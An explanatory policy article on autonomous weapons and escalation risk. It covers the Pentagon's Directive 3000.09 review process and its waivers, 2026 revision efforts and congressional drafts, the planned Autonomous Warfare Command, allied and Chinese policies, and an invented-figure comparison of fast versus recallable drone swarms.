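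An automatic conventional threat is easier to prove than an automatic nuclear one because a defender can demonstrate only the conventional one by carrying it out routinely. If the defender's machines shoot down every uncrewed aircraft that crosses an announced line, the rival can see that the threat is real. But a rival can exploit any fixed rule, and it can exploit this one with decoys.

Schwartz and Horowitz also consider the risks of automated drones much smaller than those of automated nuclear launch, because drones are far less destructive. A 26 per cent chance of one mistaken drone strike in 300 days might be tolerable in the middle of a war, but it would be reckless in peacetime along a border with a nuclear power.

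Conventional attacks could also contribute to a false alarm in an automatic nuclear system. RAND lists a false indication of attack from Dead Hand as one of three scenarios for inadvertent nuclear conflict, and notes that analysts generally think nuclear use is more likely during a conventional war. Conventional missiles aimed at an army's headquarters could cut the communication links whose loss such a system treats as a sign that the leadership is dead. An attacker could avoid those links if it knew which ones they were, but their owner has good reason to keep that secret.

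## How do planners weigh these choices in practice?

Only a national leader could order an automatic nuclear arsenal, but officials well below that level settle most choices about conventional drones, including how fast a drone may react and what it does when jamming cuts its link. In the United States these officials follow Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version and sets out the tests and approvals a weapon needs. Horowitz, who led the update as a Pentagon official, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense.

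### Which weapons need senior approval

Suppose the American commander in the Pacific wants a drone that can find and sink landing ships while an enemy jams its radio. The commander reports the need, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff assesses it. Officials then decide whether the drone counts as autonomous, which depends on who selects the target. If an operator picks a particular flotilla and the drone attacks only those ships, it is semi-autonomous. It is autonomous if the operator tells it to attack any landing ship of a certain class, because under the directive a type of target is not a "specific target group".

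Only the autonomous version needs approval from senior officials. Whether anyone can recall the drone does not affect its classification. A drone that flies for an hour without contact towards a flotilla approved as a target therefore does not need senior approval, even though it might arrive after a ceasefire. It must still meet the directive's general standards for design and testing.

Some autonomous weapons are exempt from senior review as well:

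- Supervised systems that defend staffed bases or crewed ships, aircraft and vehicles against very fast or very numerous attacks, provided their targets are equipment rather than people.
- Supervised systems that defend drones and uncrewed vessels on operations, with the same limit on targets.
- Systems that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, which would seem to include many jammers.

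The exemptions for supervised defences roughly match a rule that allows machine speed only for defence. The exemption for jammers is harder to justify, given the risk of escalation. In the earlier example of the two swarms, blue's automatic jamming made red's drones open fire.

The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, mines or unarmed vehicles. An automatic cyber counterattack needs no approval under it, nor does an unarmed undersea vehicle that follows a rival's nuclear-missile submarines, though either could alarm a nuclear power. The directive also excludes software that isn't part of a weapon system. CSIS argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should now include the software that combines sensor reports, selects targets and decides when to strike.

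### Two reviews and fourteen criteria

If the landing-ship drone counts as autonomous, three officials must approve it before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Engineers then test it in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and look for unexpected behaviour. The drone must pass a second review before it enters service, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the one for research and engineering. If its algorithms, mission, targets or surroundings change substantially, it must go through both reviews again.

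| Subject | Before development, officials verify that | Before fielding, officials verify that |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design allows "appropriate levels" of it | Training, doctrine and controls have demonstrated it |
| Limits | The weapon finishes attacks within the intended time and area, or else stops or asks an operator | |
| Bystanders | The design and planned use take account of risks to anything that isn't a target | |
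| Failures | The design makes them unlikely and limits the harm | Safeguards are in place, and someone is watching for new causes of failure |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed performance, and engineers can correct unwanted behaviour quickly |
| Users | | Training is adequate (one criterion), and operators can understand the controls and switch functions off (another) |
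| AI principles | Plans exist to follow the Pentagon's ethical principles | The weapon's use will follow them |
| Law | Lawyers have done a preliminary review | Lawyers have done a full review |

None of the fourteen criteria mentions deterrence, escalation or how a rival might interpret the weapon, though several reduce the risk of accidental escalation. The directive aims to prevent "unintended engagements", which it defines as the use of force against people or objects that commanders did not mean to target. The requirement to stop or consult an operator also favours drones with expiry times and geographic limits.

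These criteria do not cover inadvertent escalation. The American bombers that Sobolev complained about in 1958 were doing what their commanders intended, so a similar system could pass both reviews today. The directive also calls for transparent technology, but only in the sense that the Pentagon's own personnel can understand and audit it.

Escalation is most useful to consider at the first design review, when changes still cost little, because engineers fix some of the relevant features early. Commanders can't decide in a crisis to recall a drone that has no receiver for a recall order. Still, there is a reasonable case for leaving escalation out of design reviews, because how alarming a drone is depends largely on where commanders put it and what orders they give, and those decisions come later, in war plans and rules of engagement. A thousand drones in a warehouse in Japan may worry a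 rival much less than fifty circling near its coast.

The officials can still consider it. A working group advises them on "the full range of relevant DoD interests", and its members include people from the under secretary for policy's office and the Joint Staff's strategy directorate. Those members are the most likely to raise the subject, but the directive does not require them to.

### Waivers

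In cases of urgent military need, the deputy defence secretary can waive the senior reviews, but the directive's separate testing requirements still apply. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, included in the AGORA database of AI laws, now requires the defence secretary to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any waiver, giving the reason, the weapon and how long the waiver will last.

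An urgent need is likely to arise in a crisis, when a rival is watching most closely for signs of attack and an error would do the most harm. Congress might not hear of the waiver until a month later, and the drones could already have been in action by then.

### The order to revise the directive

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which told the defence secretary to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026) describes a sweeping revision of Biden-era safeguards. The deadline passed in early September, but a search of public sources in early December found no revised text. One may exist, but the 2023 version remains the best guide to American procedure.

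The memorandum aims to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to adapt commercial and open-source AI, according to a letter from Senator Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat. Earlier, in February and March, the Pentagon took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, links such moves to growing unease in the Senate.

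### The case for fielding faster

A drone that is still in testing can't stop an invasion, and a rival who knows this may attack before it enters service. Hegseth argued in January that the dangers of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", meaning the harm from AI that doesn't do quite what its makers intend. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, said in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that any policy may be out of date within six months and has to account for what adversaries are developing.

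The argument is strongest when a rival has a temporary advantage. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of an invasion is 4 per cent a year without the new drones and 1 per cent with them. An extra year of testing then adds 3 percentage points to the risk of war. If skipping the tests leaves a flaw with a 1.5 per cent chance each year of starting a war by accident, the flaw adds as much risk in about two years. Delay is the better choice only if soldiers would have taken longer than that to find the flaw. The real dispute also depends on how a temporary gap in the defence compares with a flaw that nobody has found yet.

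Horowitz told NOTUS that he was less worried than others about a revision because he trusts the armed forces to want reliable weapons. They have good reason to want them, but the failures commanders see most clearly are the ones that lose battles. A drone that is reliable in battle can still frighten a rival into attacking first.

### Gallego's objections

Gallego's letter, sent a week after the memorandum, is mainly about friendly fire and civilian deaths, but it also contains an argument about deterrence. If an American drone killed people in an allied country, that country might restrict the use of its bases or airspace, and the United States would find it harder to defend anyone in the region. An adversary that wanted this result could manipulate a hastily fielded drone into causing such an incident. Gallego asked whether the Pentagon had assessed this danger and whether it had briefed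 allies about autonomous weapons on their territory.

This is plausible, because an enemy can easily exploit a fixed rule or fool an image-recognition program. However, one accident might not make an ally close its bases, especially if it fears invasion more than drones. Gallego had received no reply when NOTUS interviewed him the following week.

A Pentagon official told NOTUS that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator has always been in the loop. The directive doesn't require this. It calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" and allows weapons that choose their own targets. The official may have meant that a person always decides to activate the weapon. A foreign government comparing the statement with the text would have trouble knowing which to believe, so the statement provides weak assurance.

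Staffing is a problem for both sides of the argument. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), six officials had identified risks in using their systems in operations, and three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring the systems after deployment. The sample was small, and some projects were at an early stage. The article also reports that the division that helps teach staff the Pentagon's guidelines on responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts. Liang reports that the Pentagon also proposed cutting the budget of its operational testing office by two-thirds. A cut of that size would probably mean longer waits for new drones or less testing, whereas more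 testers could shorten the wait without lowering the standard.

### The Senate's proposed rules

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write much of the directive into law. According to Liang, the bill endorses autonomous weapons and directs the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of them, but adds more specific requirements. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system and intervene or terminate its actions. The system would need fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control, and would have to record how it selected targets. The Pentagon would also collect data on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

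The near-miss records might be especially useful, because they could reveal a flaw shared by a whole fleet before it killed anyone. The requirement for termination would be harder to apply. An operator can't stop a drone that has lost contact, so a strict reading would rule out the drones that best survive jamming. A looser reading might allow a timer that ends the attack after 30 minutes. It is unclear from Liang's account which reading the committee intended, and how much denial the United States gave up for control would depend on that reading.

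The draft would also prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would not prohibit AI from choosing nuclear targets, a ban Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill. The House Armed Services Committee's version would instead require the Pentagon to update its own directive. The Pentagon would have to consider many of the same subjects but would have more discretion.

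The House passed its bill by 216 to 212 in July, according to Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026). In the Senate, a vote to begin debate failed by 50 to 46, MeriTalk reports. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text, and House leaders released the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which includes a section on autonomy requirements for uncrewed surface vessels. The two versions still differed, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026). Neither had become law, so the June rules on supervision and termination did not yet bind the Pentagon.

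### What Autonomous Warfare Command is for

While Congress debated the rules, Hegseth began creating a headquarters to speed up the use of drones. Peniston (2026), in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*, reports that it would be the military's twelfth combatant command. A team called Project Agincourt is setting it up, and Vincent gives the timetable from a memo of 30 November:

- By 4 December 2026, the team was to issue guidance to the armed forces, including instructions on careers in robotics.
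- By 31 December, it is to consult Congress on the command's powers over purchasing and other matters that normally belong to the individual services.
- By 7 January 2027, the Pentagon is to send the president its choice of commander.
- By 1 October 2027, the command is to reach its initial operating capability.

A new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress, and the Senate committee's draft would permit one. According to the memo, the defence secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't pass legislation.

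The approved mission is to quickly build and sustain "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities", and to deliver lasting combat power "while winning the cost exchange". A side wins the cost exchange if it destroys equipment worth more than it spends. This matters for deterrence by denial because a rival who expects to run out of expensive missiles while shooting down cheap drones has less reason to start a long war.

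Drones can look most cost-effective in a surprise attack. Suppose 100 drones cost $50,000 each, or $5 million. If they catch a rival's aircraft parked in the open, they might destroy ten worth $30 million each, a ratio of value destroyed to drone cost of 60 to 1. If the aircraft have already scattered, the drones might destroy only one, a ratio of 6 to 1. A planner who judged drones only by this ratio would favour those best suited to striking first, even though they could make a crisis less stable.

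A defensive drone can also score well. A $5,000 interceptor that destroys a $50,000 attack drone returns 10 to 1 without threatening anyone's bases. The ratio doesn't show that this is better for assurance than an airfield raid. It also doesn't measure wars prevented, the main result of successful deterrence. The command could also measure how many drones would survive a first strike, or how many would respond to a recall.

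### China, Britain and NATO

Published policies elsewhere focus more on human control than on approving particular weapons. In a 2022 paper for the Geneva talks, China called some autonomous weapons unacceptable and listed five characteristics, including that nobody can stop them once they have started and that they can learn beyond what people expect. If a weapon must have all five, the category is very narrow and would exclude a drone swarm that operators could recall, however fast it attacked.

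China had also submitted a position paper on military AI to the United Nations the year before. It urged countries, especially major powers, to avoid strategic miscalculation and the escalation of conflicts. The American directive has no equivalent passage. But the paper is a diplomatic statement, and Beijing hasn't published a procedure requiring Chinese drones to pass such a test.

Britain's 2022 policy rejects weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". That involvement could mean supervising the weapon in real time or setting its limits beforehand, so the policy leaves room for drones that operate without a communications link. NATO's 2021 principles require that people be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves unexpectedly, in wording close to the Pentagon's ethical principles. Allies that share these principles may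 find it easier to operate together, but a rival could not tell from them what a particular drone does when jammed.

### Does anyone assess escalation?

Wong and colleagues at RAND recommended in 2020 that planners evaluate the escalatory potential of new systems and, separately, of new operating concepts, or how forces plan to use those systems. Concepts need their own evaluation because the same system can be more or less alarming depending on its use. For example, armed undersea vehicles guarding a harbour would alarm a rival far less than the same vehicles near the rival's submarine base.

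The directive's reviews cover the weapon and its planned use but don't require this assessment. Pentagon planners may do such studies in secret, and outside researchers have done some of the work publicly through war games. Those games usually test a general kind of force, such as reconnaissance drones, or a rival's use of AI. They seldom examine a particular weapon while officials are still deciding whether to build it.

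At the first review, planners could start their assessment by asking what the rival would see of the weapon on radar and satellite, and what its commanders would conclude if the link failed during a ceasefire. A team playing the rival could then go through a crisis in which the drones work perfectly, because existing tests already cover malfunctions.

The results would be uncertain, because American officers playing the role of Chinese officers may misjudge them badly, and opponents of almost any weapon can invent a crisis in which it leads to war. Giving the assessors a veto would therefore be risky. A more modest rule would require the officials to record what they expect a rival to think and to revisit that judgement when they learn more.

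### Two imaginary swarms

Suppose a government has to choose between two swarms that cost the same to defend an island. The *fast swarm* reacts at machine speed and keeps attacking approved ships after it loses contact. The *recallable swarm* needs a person's approval for each attack and returns to base if jamming cuts it off. Officials score each from 0 to 10, where 10 is best. All figures in this example are invented.

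| | Fast swarm | Recallable swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | 9 | 5 |
| Credibility | 7 | 6 |
| Assurance | 3 | 8 |
| Safety from accidents | 4 | 8 |

The fast swarm scores slightly higher on credibility because a rival can't count on jamming or a hesitant commander to stop it. If all four qualities matter equally, the recallable swarm scores higher overall, 6.75 to 5.75.

The officials then consider two situations. In a surprise invasion, the rival has already decided it wants the island and is judging whether it can take it. They give denial half the weight, credibility 30 per cent, and assurance and safety 10 per cent each. In a tense standoff, neither side wants a war but each fears the other is about to attack. Here they give assurance and safety 30 per cent each, and denial and credibility 20 per cent each.

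| | Fast swarm | Recallable swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise invasion | **7.3** | 5.9 |
| Tense standoff | 5.3 | **7.0** |

The ranking reverses even though neither swarm has changed. If the officials weight the two situations purely by likelihood, they should buy the fast swarm only if they think the surprise invasion is more than about 55 per cent likely to be the one they face.

### What the scores hide

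A rival either attacks or doesn't, so a defence that falls just short of deterring it may be worth little. The recallable swarm may therefore be a weaker second choice against an invasion than its score of 5.9 suggests. The calculation from the first section shows this better. Suppose again that the rival values the island at 100, expects a punishment worth −40 on average, and values holding back at 10 if it feels safe.

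In the surprise invasion, the swarms are in storage, so the rival does not fear a stray attack while it waits. The rival plans to jam the defender's links. In the standoff, the defender has backup relays in the air, which improves the recallable swarm's chances. But armed drones are now on patrol, and the rival fears a mistaken strike that would do 150 units of damage. It estimates the chance of such a strike at 20 per cent for the fast swarm and 2 per cent for the recallable one.

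| | Chance that the attack succeeds | Value of attacking | Value of holding back | Does the rival attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise invasion, fast swarm | 30% | −10 | 10 | No |
| Surprise invasion, recallable swarm | 55% | 15 | 10 | Yes |
| Tense standoff, fast swarm | 30% | −10 | −20 | Yes |
| Tense standoff, recallable swarm | 45% | 5 | 7 | No |

Each swarm fails completely in one of the situations. In the standoff, the rival expects to lose by attacking the fast swarm's owner, but it attacks anyway because it expects to lose more by waiting.

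The table also shows how much each swarm would have to improve to deter the rival, which the scores did not show because they only measured which swarm was better. The recallable swarm would deter the invasion if better links cut the rival's chance of success from 55 per cent to just under 50. The fast swarm would deter in the standoff if the rival put the chance of a mistaken strike below about 13 per cent. Adding more drones to the fast swarm would do less for assurance than keeping its drones in their hangars or limiting where they can fly.

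The officials also scored the swarms based on their own understanding rather than the rival's. If the government keeps the fast swarm's resistance to jamming secret, the rival might rate its denial at 5 instead of 9. The fast swarm's score for the surprise invasion would then fall to 5.3, below the recallable swarm's 5.9. Similarly, the recallable swarm deserves its 8 for assurance only if the rival believes the drones will go home.

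Averaging the two situations is also a problem because buying the swarm affects how likely each one is. A government with the fast swarm may face fewer planned invasions but more standoffs that get out of hand, so it can't estimate the odds first and then decide whether to buy the swarm.

Finally, the choice was artificial, because a swarm can have speed or independence from the link without the other, and a government could buy some of each kind. It could patrol with recallable drones during a crisis and keep the fast ones in shelters until an invasion fleet sailed. That would come close to deterring the rival in both situations, provided the shelters survived the first attack and the rival believed the fast drones were still inside.
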